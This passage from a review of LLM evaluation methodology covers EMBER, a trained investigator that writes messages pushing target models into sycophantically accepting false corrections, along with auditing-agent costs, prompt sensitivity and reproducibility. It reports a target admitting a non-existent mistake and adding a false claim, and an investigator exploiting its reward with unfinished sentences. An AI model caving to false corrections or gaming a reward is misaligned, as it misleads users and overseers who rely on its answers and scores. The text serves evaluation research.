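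On that task, the old benchmark cases beat both versions of EMBER on three of the five targets and on average. With only 20 conversations, each one counts for 5 percentage points, so the exact gaps are uncertain. Errors by the judging model probably don't explain the gaps. On 201 responses that the researchers labelled by hand, 94% of the failures the judging model reported were real, and it caught 83% of the real failures. If those figures hold generally, the true failure rate is about 1.13 times the measured rate (0.94/0.83). This would raise EMBER's 22.2% on Llama to about 25%, still well short of 40%.

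The result also limits what Huang and colleagues can conclude about saturation, the point at which a fixed test stops finding failures because new models pass nearly all of it. The self-affirmation cases came out in February 2024, and models released within a year had saturated them. The inference memory cases still produced failures in three targets at least 35% of the time. But they did so only 5% of the time in the two largest targets, where EMBER reached 13% and 16%, so they may be saturating too. Saturation affects cost because every team that uses a published benchmark shares the fixed cost of writing it, but as s approaches zero, c/s grows without limit and someone has to write new cases.

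The gap on self-affirmation is partly due to tone. More than two thirds of the benchmark's objections were mild, such as asking whether the answer wasn't something else or saying "Really?" and offering an alternative. Against Llama, every objection from the one-message version of EMBER amounted to "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake." A person could have written that in a few seconds. Huang and colleagues didn't test what people would write after seeing the mild objections fail, so the comparison is between people's first draft and the result of 7,000 trials.

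The reward also encouraged that wording. On self-affirmation, it was based on the log-probability of "I made a mistake" and similar phrases, and demanding an admission is an efficient way to raise it. In one success, Llama admitted a mistake about how long binary search takes, then repeated its original answer for the average case. It did add a false statement about the worst case, but much of what the scorer counted there was obedience. This kind of reward requires access to the target's probabilities, but it distinguishes between messages that all fail, unlike the yes-or-no reward on inference memory. That may be one reason why EMBER did better on self-affirmation.

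EMBER tends to settle on one pattern. A 46% success rate on 73 questions means about 34 successes, but a developer who reads them learns only one thing about Llama. In the formula above, m is 1, and that one finding takes all 7,000 conversations plus the training. Huang and colleagues got different patterns by training separate models on single questions, though some of those patterns worked poorly on the other questions. Each of these runs used as many queries as training on the full set, so finding ten patterns could take 70,000 conversations.

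The offline method produced more varied messages. It used 140,000 conversations, about as many as 20 EMBER runs on self-affirmation, so it could become more efficient for a researcher studying many behaviours. Huang and colleagues suggest this may happen beyond 100 behaviours. But spreading those conversations over many behaviours helps only if the method finds the behaviours, and it found nothing for inference memory on any target.

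### The knowledge people put in

Much of EMBER's success depended on a person writing the objective into the investigator's instructions. Huang and colleagues varied these instructions with Mistral as the target. When the instructions omitted the objective, leaving only the reward to indicate it, success stayed below 10%. Stating the objective raised success to about 40%. Having the investigator also name a strategy before writing each message raised it to almost 80%, while adding examples of strategies made no improvement. The main results give 58% for the same target, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

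The sentence was not enough by itself either, since the instructed model also had it and succeeded only 2.7% of the time on Mistral. Written knowledge and feedback worked well only together, probably because the reward can't reinforce the right kind of behaviour until the model tries it.

The researchers also tried at least five versions of the instructions for each task, wrote penalties for repetition and bad formatting, and adjusted the sampling to stop the model from sending unfinished sentences, which had sometimes let it exploit the reward. A count of queries does not include this work. Spending more to train a bigger investigator would not have helped, since one with twice as many parameters averaged 49% over three targets, compared with 52% for the small one.

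Holtzman and Tan claim that prompting takes fewer resources than methods that retrain a model. Huang and colleagues' results neither confirm nor refute this claim. Huang and colleagues count queries but not working hours, including those spent making the benchmarks. They also start from failures that the benchmark writers had already described. Prompting may well be the more efficient way to discover that models give in to false corrections, and a search the more efficient way to find the wording that makes a new model do so.

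### Computing for gradient search

Researchers measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. *Neural Thickets* (2026) gives the standard estimates. For a model with P parameters and a text of L tokens, a forward pass takes about 2PL operations and a backward pass about 4PL. Computing a gradient requires both, or about 6PL. If a search then runs the model on each of 100 candidate tokens suggested by the gradient, that takes another 200PL. The gradient therefore accounts for only about 3% of the computation, and testing the candidates accounts for the rest.

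*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) estimates that one step of greedy coordinate gradient on Llama 3.1 8B takes 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations, and that sampling one 256-token response takes 3.8 × 10¹². A step therefore takes as much computation as about 87 responses, and a 500-step search takes as much as about 43,000. With the same computation as that search, a researcher could sample more than 200 responses to each of 200 hand-written prompts.

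The same estimates give a rough figure for EMBER, assuming 500 tokens per conversation. Training an investigator with 4 billion parameters on 7,000 conversations takes 6PL operations per conversation, or about 8 × 10¹⁶ in total. Running a target with 8 billion parameters takes about 6 × 10¹⁶ more. The total equals roughly 420 steps of gradient search, so training an investigator for the whole self-affirmation task may need no more computing than one long search for a prompt. Actual running times could differ a good deal, because generating text one token at a time uses hardware less efficiently than processing it all at once.

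The compute needed grows in proportion to the target model's parameter count, so each step on a 70-billion-parameter model would take about nine times as much as on the 8-billion-parameter one. Even supporters of gradient methods recommend them only in some cases. *BayesPO* (2026) presents a gradient-guided search for ordinary tasks as worth the compute only if people will use the prompt many times, the prompt has to be very reliable, or a good starting prompt still contains a few local mistakes.

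### Prices of rewriting loops

A search that has a language model rewrite the prompt avoids backward passes, but still has to test each new wording. *From Monolithic to Modular* (2026) estimates the number of model calls for several methods. For the simplest, it is

T · (K · N + K · g)

where T is the number of rounds, K the number of new prompts per round, N the number of validation questions, and g the calls needed to write one prompt. With ten rounds, five prompts, 50 questions and one call per prompt, the search makes 2,500 calls to test prompts and only 50 to write them. Halving the number of questions saves almost half the cost, at the price of noisier scores.

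In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), one optimisation on the TREC task cost between $2.80 and $10.50 in total, depending on the method. Running the target model cost $2.00 with ProTeGi, which stops testing weak prompts early, and $6.50 and $7.30 with two methods that test every candidate. The study's own method was the cheapest overall and the most accurate, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

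Methods with equal query budgets can use very different numbers of tokens. *AgentGrad* (2026) gave several methods the same number of runs on each benchmark and counted the tokens. On HoVer, a benchmark for checking claims against several documents, GEPA used 53 million tokens and another method, TextGrad, used 162 million. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, TextGrad used 15 million and GEPA used 22 million. Token counts also depend on how long the prompts grow and how much the models write.

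### Prices of auditor agents

When an auditor agent runs the tests, the target model can use only a small share of the tokens. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) measured an average of 717,000 tokens per run of Petri. A run seems to cover a pack of eight scenarios. The auditor used 65% of the tokens, the judge about 19% and the target 15%. Their own tool, SimpleAudit, used 422,000 tokens, nearly half of them on the target.

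The auditor uses so many tokens because it rereads the conversation before each new message. If every turn adds 1,000 tokens, the auditor reads 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 30,000, or 465,000 tokens, in an audit of 30 turns. An audit of 15 turns needs 120,000, about a quarter as many. Meridian Labs' *Running Audits*, the guide to the current version of Petri, lists limiting the number of turns as one of the two main ways to control costs. The other is compressing long conversations, which loses some detail.

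Providers charge less for text that a model has recently processed. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) lists Claude Opus 4.7 prices of $5 per million new input tokens, $25 per million output tokens, and $0.50 per million input tokens reread from storage. At those prices, the auditor and judge in an average Petri run would cost about $1.90, or $3.50 without the discount, plus the cost of the target. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) reports that an average audit by Claude Sonnet 4 cost about $1 and took 24 turns and several minutes.

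One run is rarely enough to give a reliable score. In SimpleAudit, the score from a single run on a safety-trained model typically differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. With nine runs, the difference fell to 0.9 points. Ten Petri runs at the prices above would cost about $19 per target.

Using a small model as the judge to save money can be a mistake. Gautam and colleagues compared small judging models with GPT-5. The smallest, with 4 billion parameters, gave a mild rating or a pass to 44% of the cases that GPT-5 had rated as serious. If GPT-5 was right, a researcher using the small judge would need about 1.8 times as many attempts per finding. Judges with 35 and 122 billion parameters missed about 10%. Meridian Labs recommends using the strongest available model as the judge, and notes that extra reasoning by the judge uses tokens once per audit, while extra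 reasoning by the auditor uses them on every turn.

These tools mainly save human labour. Anthropic says testing a hypothesis with Petri takes only minutes of hands-on work, though that leaves out the time people spend revising seeds and checking results. In its first large test, Anthropic collected 555 transcripts and 2,775 sets of scores for each target. Transcripts often run to tens of thousands of tokens. If each were 20,000 tokens, or about 15,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need an hour per transcript and about 14 working weeks for one target, which would cost more than $33,000 at $60 an hour.

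## Whether results survive rewording, repetition and a change of model

A study's result may hold only for one wording of the prompt, one run of the procedure or one version of the model. Researchers can check this by changing one of these at a time. The checks matter most for claims about how often a behaviour occurs and for comparisons between models. A claim that a behaviour can occur needs only one case that others can reproduce, although a case that disappears when a comma is moved is weak evidence about ordinary use.

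### Rewording and the scorer

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the formatting of prompts that contained worked examples. The accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats. This sensitivity persisted with larger models, more examples and training to follow instructions. *State of What Art?* (2024) reported that paraphrasing the instructions also changed models' scores and ranking, and recommended testing each task with many prompts.

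Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, traced much of this sensitivity to the scoring method. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates, which GPT-4o wrote by rewording the originals. A common automatic method for scoring multiple-choice questions takes the option with the highest probability as the model's answer, regardless of what the model would write. If a model would normally begin with "The answer is", all the options may have low probabilities, and small details of the prompt can then determine which is highest.

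With this scorer, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template. The standard deviation was 28 points. When a judging model read the responses and compared them with the correct answers, it fell to 0.5 points. (The study also gives a range of 17 points for the judge's scores. Twelve values with such a small standard deviation can't be that far apart, so this is probably a misprint.)

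Rankings became more stable too. Hua and colleagues measured this by the rank correlation between templates, which is 1 if the models rank in the same order under both templates and around 0 if the orders are unrelated. For four open models on ARC-Challenge, the average correlation rose from 0.30 to 0.92 with the judge. On GPQA Diamond, a much harder set of science questions, it rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. Adding three closed models raised the GPQA Diamond figure to 0.90, probably because models that differ more are easier to rank. On mathematics problems, a rule-based scorer that recognised equivalent expressions did as well as the judge, so researchers don't always need a judging model to avoid the problem.

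People then graded 12 responses, one per template, to each of 50 questions per benchmark. On 73% of the questions, the responses were either all correct or all incorrect. On GPQA Diamond, this was true of only 52%, so the wording affected correctness on almost half of the questions. Average accuracy varied little between templates because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. An average is therefore more robust to rewording than a single response quoted as evidence.

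### Facts, opinions and changes inside the model

Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, compared questions that have a correct answer with questions about values and political opinions. They used three datasets of each type and instruction-tuned models from four open families, at temperature zero. Their measure of consistency is the share of prompt variants that produce a question's most common answer. If a model agrees with a statement in four variants and disagrees in one, its consistency is 80%. The averages were:

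| Change to the prompt | Factual questions | Opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the answer options | 48.5% | 32.8% |
| Labels of the options (such as numbers for letters) | 82.7% | 77.1% |
| Layout | 87.3% | 74.3% |
| Paraphrase | 93.8% | 88.8% |
| Spelling mistakes | 93.8% | 91.7% |
| Logically equivalent instructions | 94.3% | 92.8% |
| Synonyms | 93.8% | 93.3% |

The option-order figures need confirmation. With four options and many variants, consistency can't fall below about 25%, so 32.8% would mean that reordering made the answers almost random. Kamal and colleagues tracked the correct answer when they moved it, but opinion questions have no correct answer to track. If they compared letters instead of the options those letters labelled, a model that always chose the same option would look inconsistent. Without the option-order row, average consistency is 91% for factual questions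 and 86% for opinions, so opinions remain less stable.

Kamal and colleagues suggest that a model may treat the wording of an opinion question as a cue about how to respond. They conclude that researchers should not read a single answer to a survey question as the model's belief unless the answer stays the same when the question is reworded.

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, looked for instability that does not show in the answer. They measured interactions, which are the effects that words have only in combination. Let v be the log-odds of the correct answer when the model sees some of the words and the rest are masked. For two words,

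interaction = v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither)

In their example, "green hand" means a beginner, a meaning neither word has alone. Suppose the value is 1 with both words present, −2.9 with only "green", −2.8 with only "hand" and −3 with neither. The interaction is then 1 + 2.9 + 2.8 − 3 = 3.7.

The researchers measured interactions in 50 open models under templates that differed in details such as capitalisation. In the cases they examined, 60% to 80% of the strong interactions reversed sign or changed by more than a factor of two even though the answer stayed the same. Interactions were more stable in larger models, in models fine-tuned on instructions, and in prompts with at least one worked example. They were less stable in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

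Interactions among many words were the least stable, but this may partly result from how they are calculated. An interaction among ten words adds and subtracts 1,024 values of v, so small changes in each value can add up to a large change in the interaction. The measure is also an imperfect guide to behaviour, since most of the unstable interactions in these cases didn't change the answer.

The three studies are compatible. Models trained to follow instructions usually keep their answers when only the words change, and their average accuracy varies little if the scorer recognises a correct answer in any form. Changing the layout or how the options are presented has more effect than swapping synonyms, and a stable average can hide changes on individual questions. Qin and colleagues found that instruction tuning and scale reduce sensitivity, which is consistent with Sclar and colleagues' finding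 that they don't remove it.

Results may vary less with rewording on tasks that models do well. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave one model 11 versions of each of 12,000 instructions and had another model score the responses out of 100. Scores varied less between versions for instructions with a higher average score, and a straight line fitted to this relationship explained 70% of the variance. But one bad response both lowers the average and raises the variation. Ten scores of 90 and one of 40 have a mean of 85.5 and a standard deviation of 15, compared with 90 and 0 without the bad one. Some versions also added irrelevant background or deliberate ambiguity, so the study measured more than the effect of rewording.

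### Estimating performance over many wordings

Testing a model on 14,000 questions, each worded with 100 different templates, takes 1.4 million responses. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024) introduced PromptEval, which collects a small part of these responses and estimates the rest. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that can compare pupils who answered different questions.

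*Beyond the Singular* (2025) describes the simplest model of this type, for comparing language models. Applied to templates, it is

probability of a correct response = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

where θ is how well the template works and b is how difficult the question is. Say one template gets 50% right on hard questions, with b = 1, and another gets 62% right on easy questions, with b = −0.5. The formula gives θ = 1 for the template that had the hard questions and θ ≈ 0 for the other. On a test with equal numbers of hard and easy questions, the first template should then score about 66% and the second 45%, although the raw scores suggested the opposite order. Responses to other templates supply the difficulty of each question.

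On MMLU, PromptEval estimated the spread of scores over 100 templates using one to four times as many responses as a single-template test needs. For a test of 14,000 questions, that would be 140 to 560 responses per template. The estimates apply only to the templates that the researcher supplies, so a narrow set can still mislead. The simple formula also assumes that a better template helps on every question, so it would miss a template that helps with algebra but hurts with history.

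### Rankings by mean and by best prompt

Once a study has scores for several wordings, it has to decide how to combine them, and this choice can determine which model wins. In this invented example, two models answer the same questions with five wordings:

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | 70 | 66 | 58 | 74 | 66 | 74 |
| B | 68 | 68 | 67 | 66 | 71 | 68 | 71 |

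B has the higher mean, but A has the higher maximum. *State of What Art?* recommends using the mean to measure how robust a model's performance is, and the best prompt to choose a model for an application. This is because a company building a product can find A's best prompt and use it every time, while members of the public will phrase the same request in many ways. A study that used only one wording would have favoured B with three of the five wordings and A with the other two.

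Neither ranking is reliable with so little data. B's lead over A on the five wordings is 6, −2, 1, 8 and −3 points. If the wordings are a random sample, the average lead of 2 points has a standard error of 2.2 points. A's score of 74 may be partly luck, so a researcher would have to reproduce that score on new questions before recommending A.

Changing the prompt affects rankings most where models have similar scores. *MÖVE* (2026) tested 15 models on tasks from the German public sector. Changing the prompt typically moved a model's overall score by 0.034, while the best and worst models were 0.242 apart. The strong models stayed clearly ahead of the weak ones, but some in the middle moved several places in the ranking.

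Optimising the prompts can cause larger changes. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) tested six models with five prompting methods and found that using the best prompt changed the models' ranking on five of seven benchmarks. OpenAI's o3-mini stayed first overall, but its lead shrank.

Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization before Evaluation*, optimised the prompt separately for each of five models on eight datasets. They measured the effect on the rankings with Kendall's tau, which in its basic form is

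(pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The average tau was 0.23, which means that about four of the ten pairs among the five models changed order. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the top model changed from a closed one to an open one with only 8 billion parameters. With a method that also added worked examples to the prompt, the average tau over three datasets was 0.36.

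Sadjoli and colleagues ran each optimisation only once, so an unknown share of these reversals may be noise. They conclude that companies should optimise the prompt for each model before choosing one, which is reasonable if the company will also optimise its product's prompts. However, they tested chat models from 2024 and no reasoning models, for which optimisation may matter less. *Compile as Hypothesis* (2026) reports that four families of optimiser produced no gains on strong reasoning models.

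A fair comparison also depends on who chooses the prompts. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examined a leaderboard where developers can specify their own prompts for embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers for uses such as search. When the researchers gave one model its best prompt and left the others with their defaults, that model's rank changed noticeably. A developer can therefore distort the ranking just by reporting the prompt that worked best.

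### Searching for prompts that survive rewording

An optimised prompt can be sensitive to rewording. Wan, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Magic Words*, point out that most search methods reward the accuracy of one exact wording and seldom check its paraphrases. A search can therefore end at a prompt that scores much better than close paraphrases of it.

Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction*, added stability to the score. Their program paraphrases each candidate prompt and measures the flip rate, the share of answers that change. In one version, it then maximises

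0.5 · accuracy − 0.5 · flip rate

In an invented example, a prompt with 84% accuracy and a 20% flip rate scores 0.32, and one with 82% accuracy and an 8% flip rate scores 0.37. The method therefore keeps the second prompt, even though the first is more accurate. On tasks such as finding a patient's type of multiple sclerosis in medical notes, the method reduced flip rates, sometimes with a modest loss of accuracy.

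The flip rate is still useful for studying a model's behaviour after the search has finished. If a prompt makes a model back down 90% of the time and its paraphrases do so 85% of the time, the meaning of the objection probably matters. If the paraphrases succeed only 5% of the time, the effect depends on the exact wording.

### Repeating the run

Sampling noise affects any repeated study, but a repeated optimisation may also end at a different prompt. Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of variation in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*. They asked eight models to solve chess puzzles and ran six optimisers on each, except for one pairing where the optimiser did not fit the model. They used half of the 1,118 puzzles to search for prompts and the other half to test them.

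Three repeats with the same basic prompt had a standard deviation between 0 and 1.49 percentage points, depending on the model, with a median of 0.37. Three separate runs of an optimiser had a standard deviation of up to 3.46 points, with a median of 0.63 across the cases where the search found a new prompt. The spread between optimiser runs includes sampling noise, and three runs give only a rough estimate, but the typical difference between the two kinds of spread is smaller than the worst case suggests. In that case, an optimiser called COPRO raised the accuracy of Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite from 26.3% to an average of 29.1%, and a single run could easily have shown no improvement or more than twice the average improvement.

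Every run used the same test, so neither figure includes the error from the choice of puzzles. At 26% accuracy, a new random set of 559 puzzles would typically change the score by about 1.9 points. A small standard deviation over repeated runs therefore doesn't mean the result would hold on other questions.

The best optimiser raised Flash Lite's accuracy to 33.9%, putting it ahead of two models that had started above it, GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse Spark 1.2. Four of the six optimisers raised its accuracy above 32%, so the improvement was not due to one lucky run. The lead over Muse Spark is less certain, because that model averaged 32.7% with its own best optimiser, and such a small gap between averages of three runs could be chance.

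Optimisation also often fails to improve on the plain prompt. In *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared six methods on four tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, running each method three times per task. In 49% of the 72 runs, the final prompt scored below the plain one. The outcome depended heavily on the task. On HelpSteer2, all six methods beat the plain prompt on average, by up to 6.8 points. If none of the 18 runs on that task scored below the plain prompt, about two thirds of the runs on the other three tasks did.

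HelpSteer2 required ratings in a structured format that Haiku could produce but did not use by default. Every method that did well there found this format. On the other tasks, the plain prompt was already close to the best the searches could find. With only 20 training questions, the scores were also too noisy for the searches to identify small improvements, and some methods scored up to 5.6 points higher on the training questions than on the test.

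Zhang and colleagues recommend writing 10 to 20 prompts, testing them on 20 questions, and starting a long search only if the best one beats the plain prompt by more than 2 points. This check separated HelpSteer2 from the other three tasks, but four tasks are not enough to validate a threshold. The best of 20 noisy scores will often beat the plain prompt by chance, so the check needs a second set of questions.

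Repeating a search with new random seeds does not reveal a problem that all the runs share, such as a bad starting prompt. In *Reflection in the Dark* (2026), GEPA started from a deliberately defective prompt for GSM8K and reduced accuracy from 23.8% to 13.5%. A method that sometimes restarted from other starting points reached 87.6% from the same prompt. Someone who saw only the GEPA result might conclude that the model was bad at arithmetic. A study that uses a search to estimate what a model can do therefore has to vary the starting point as well as the seed.

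### Prompt hacking

Researchers with several wordings or runs have to decide which to report. If they choose the one with the highest test score, the reported result will be too high, because that score is partly due to chance. Lesort and colleagues made 18 optimisation runs on GPT-4o Mini, and no optimiser improved the model's performance significantly. If 18 runs differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the highest score will be, on average, about 1.1 points above the true score.

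To test how well prompts transfer between models, Lesort and colleagues chose the prompt with the best test score for each model. They then tested the chosen prompts three more times, which removes the luck of a single run. But they used the same 559 puzzles, so a prompt that happened to suit those puzzles kept its advantage.

*Prompt-Hacking* (2025) compares the selective use of prompts to p-hacking and warns that researchers may do it without realising. Someone who writes prompts by hand can keep rewording a message until a claim of expertise seems to increase sycophancy, and someone who runs searches can try different optimisers, seeds and starting prompts until one gives the expected result. If each attempt has a 5% chance of a false positive, 14 independent attempts have a 51% chance of producing at least one. The risk is lower when the attempts share questions, but can still be far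 above 5%.

The problem also affects studies that use language models to label data, for example to count hostile newspaper articles. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) found that errors in the labels can reverse a study's conclusion even when the statistical result looks clear. The prompt explained less than 1% of the variation in this risk, much less than the model and the task. Trying ten wordings on one model is therefore a weaker check than trying a few wordings on several models.

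In other sciences, researchers guard against p-hacking by preregistration, which means publishing the hypothesis and the analysis before collecting data. This is harder to enforce with language models, because anyone can try the prompts privately in a few minutes and then register the version that worked. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes registering the study for a model that does not exist yet, so that nobody can have tried the prompts on it. This delays the study, and the new model may behave differently for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis.

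### Moving prompts and findings to another model

A prompt found on one model often works less well on another. Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues showed this for AutoPrompt's factual-recall prompts in *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?* (2023). Using more than one model during the search produced prompts that transferred better. Those prompts contained more real English words and depended less on word order, which suggests that searching with a single model partly fits the prompt to that model.

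Newer optimisers write readable prompts, but these prompts still transfer unevenly between models. Lesort and colleagues took the best prompt from each of seven models and tried it on the others, giving 49 combinations. Accuracy rose in 31, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. The prompt with the largest gain on its own model, Flash Lite, lowered accuracy on five of the seven other models.

The prompt found on a model called Jev raised the scores of all seven other models, by between 0.2 and 3.1 points. It raised DeepSeek V4 Pro to 17.6%, above the 16.3% that the best optimiser averaged when run on DeepSeek itself. Jev chooses from a list of legal moves and can't make formatting mistakes, so a search on Jev can raise the score only by improving its choice of moves. This may be why the prompt also helped other models, but the study did not test this explanation.

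Even on the same model, an improvement can disappear when the task changes slightly. Lesort and colleagues gave three models the prompts that had helped them most on puzzles, then had them play parts of games against Stockfish, a strong chess program. None made significantly better moves on average.

Whether an optimised prompt beats a plain one can depend on the model. On HelpSteer2, all six methods tested by Zhang and colleagues beat the plain prompt with Claude Haiku, but only one did with Amazon's Nova Lite. On another task, Feedback-Bench, the pattern reversed, and one method beat the plain prompt with Haiku while four did with Nova Lite. Gong and Wen also note that an optimised prompt's advantage often fails to carry over to another benchmark or model.

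Hand-written prompts are easy to reuse on a new model, but the results may differ. Sclar and colleagues found that how well a prompt format works on one model correlates only weakly with how well it works on another, so giving every model the same format does not guarantee a fair comparison. The ready-made objections that Huang and colleagues tested worked on Mistral but not on Llama. Like GPT-4, o1 had difficulty with improbable messages in shift ciphers, but it mostly did not share GPT-4's difficulty with rare shifts.

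A finding may carry over to a new model even when the prompt that produced it does not. A newer model may resist an objection that worked on an older one but still give in to others. To test whether the newer model is less sycophantic, a prompt-based study has to try a range of objections on both models, and an optimisation-based study has to run a new search on each with the same query budget.

### Models that change or disappear

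A company can update a closed model without changing the name that users see, and it can withdraw an old version. If the measured rate of sycophancy falls from 30% in March to 22% in September, the model may have changed, or the researchers may have used a different judge or different settings. If they stored the March responses, they can score them again with the September judge. If the rate for those responses is still 30%, the change of judge did not cause the fall.

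Zhang and colleagues advise developers to repeat their tests after every model update, because an update can change which prompts help and which tasks benefit. They also warn that an optimised prompt may stop being useful before the next model replaces the current one. This matters more to a company that has paid for the prompt than to a scientist, whose claim about the old model can still be true. But once the provider withdraws the old model, nobody can check that claim by sending new prompts.

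This problem doesn't arise for models with published weights, as long as someone keeps a copy. Gradient searches need the weights, so other researchers can usually repeat them on the same model. A study with simple hand-written prompts may be impossible to repeat if its target was a closed model that no longer exists. Running the same prompts on at least one open model gives others a result they can reproduce, although it doesn't preserve the result for the closed model.

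Even current models are hard to retest when a paper omits their names or version numbers. Sadjoli and colleagues had to keep their five models anonymous and acknowledge that this makes their results difficult to reproduce. Kamal and colleagues named only the model families and recommend that future studies give exact versions and sizes.

### What others need to repeat a study

*Prompt-Hacking* lists several omissions that make studies hard to replicate. Researchers may leave out the failed prompts and what distinguished the successful ones, or fail to check slight variations, other models, newer versions and repeated use of the same model. Searches add more choices that someone else would have to reproduce:

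| What to publish | Prompt-based study | Optimisation-based study |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | All wordings, including controls and failed versions | Starting prompts and the final prompt of every run, as tokens if the search worked on tokens |
| Selection | How many wordings the researchers tried and how they chose among them | The algorithm, settings, seeds and number of runs, and the rule for choosing a prompt |
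| Questions | The full set and the distribution it came from | Separate sets for the search, the choice of prompt and the final test |
| Models | Exact version, dates, temperature and system prompt of the target | The same, plus any model that wrote, edited or judged prompts |
| Scoring | The scorer, the raw responses and a sample graded by people | The same, plus the score that the search maximised |
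| Variation | Results for each wording and for repeated responses | Results for each run, the query budget and the same search on a control model |

The raw responses are especially valuable because researchers can still use them when the model is no longer available. If Hua and colleagues are right about rigid scorers, other researchers could correct some old results by rescoring the stored responses, without running new prompts. That works only if the original study saved complete responses, rather than just a table of right and wrong answers or the probabilities of the answer options.

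Developers may include published test questions in the training data of later models. Lesort and colleagues therefore released their original puzzles along with a program that builds new sets from more recent games. Scores on an old and a new set are not directly comparable, since one set may be harder. A researcher who switches to the new set should run at least one unchanged model on both. An open model is the safest choice because it will still be available for the next switch.
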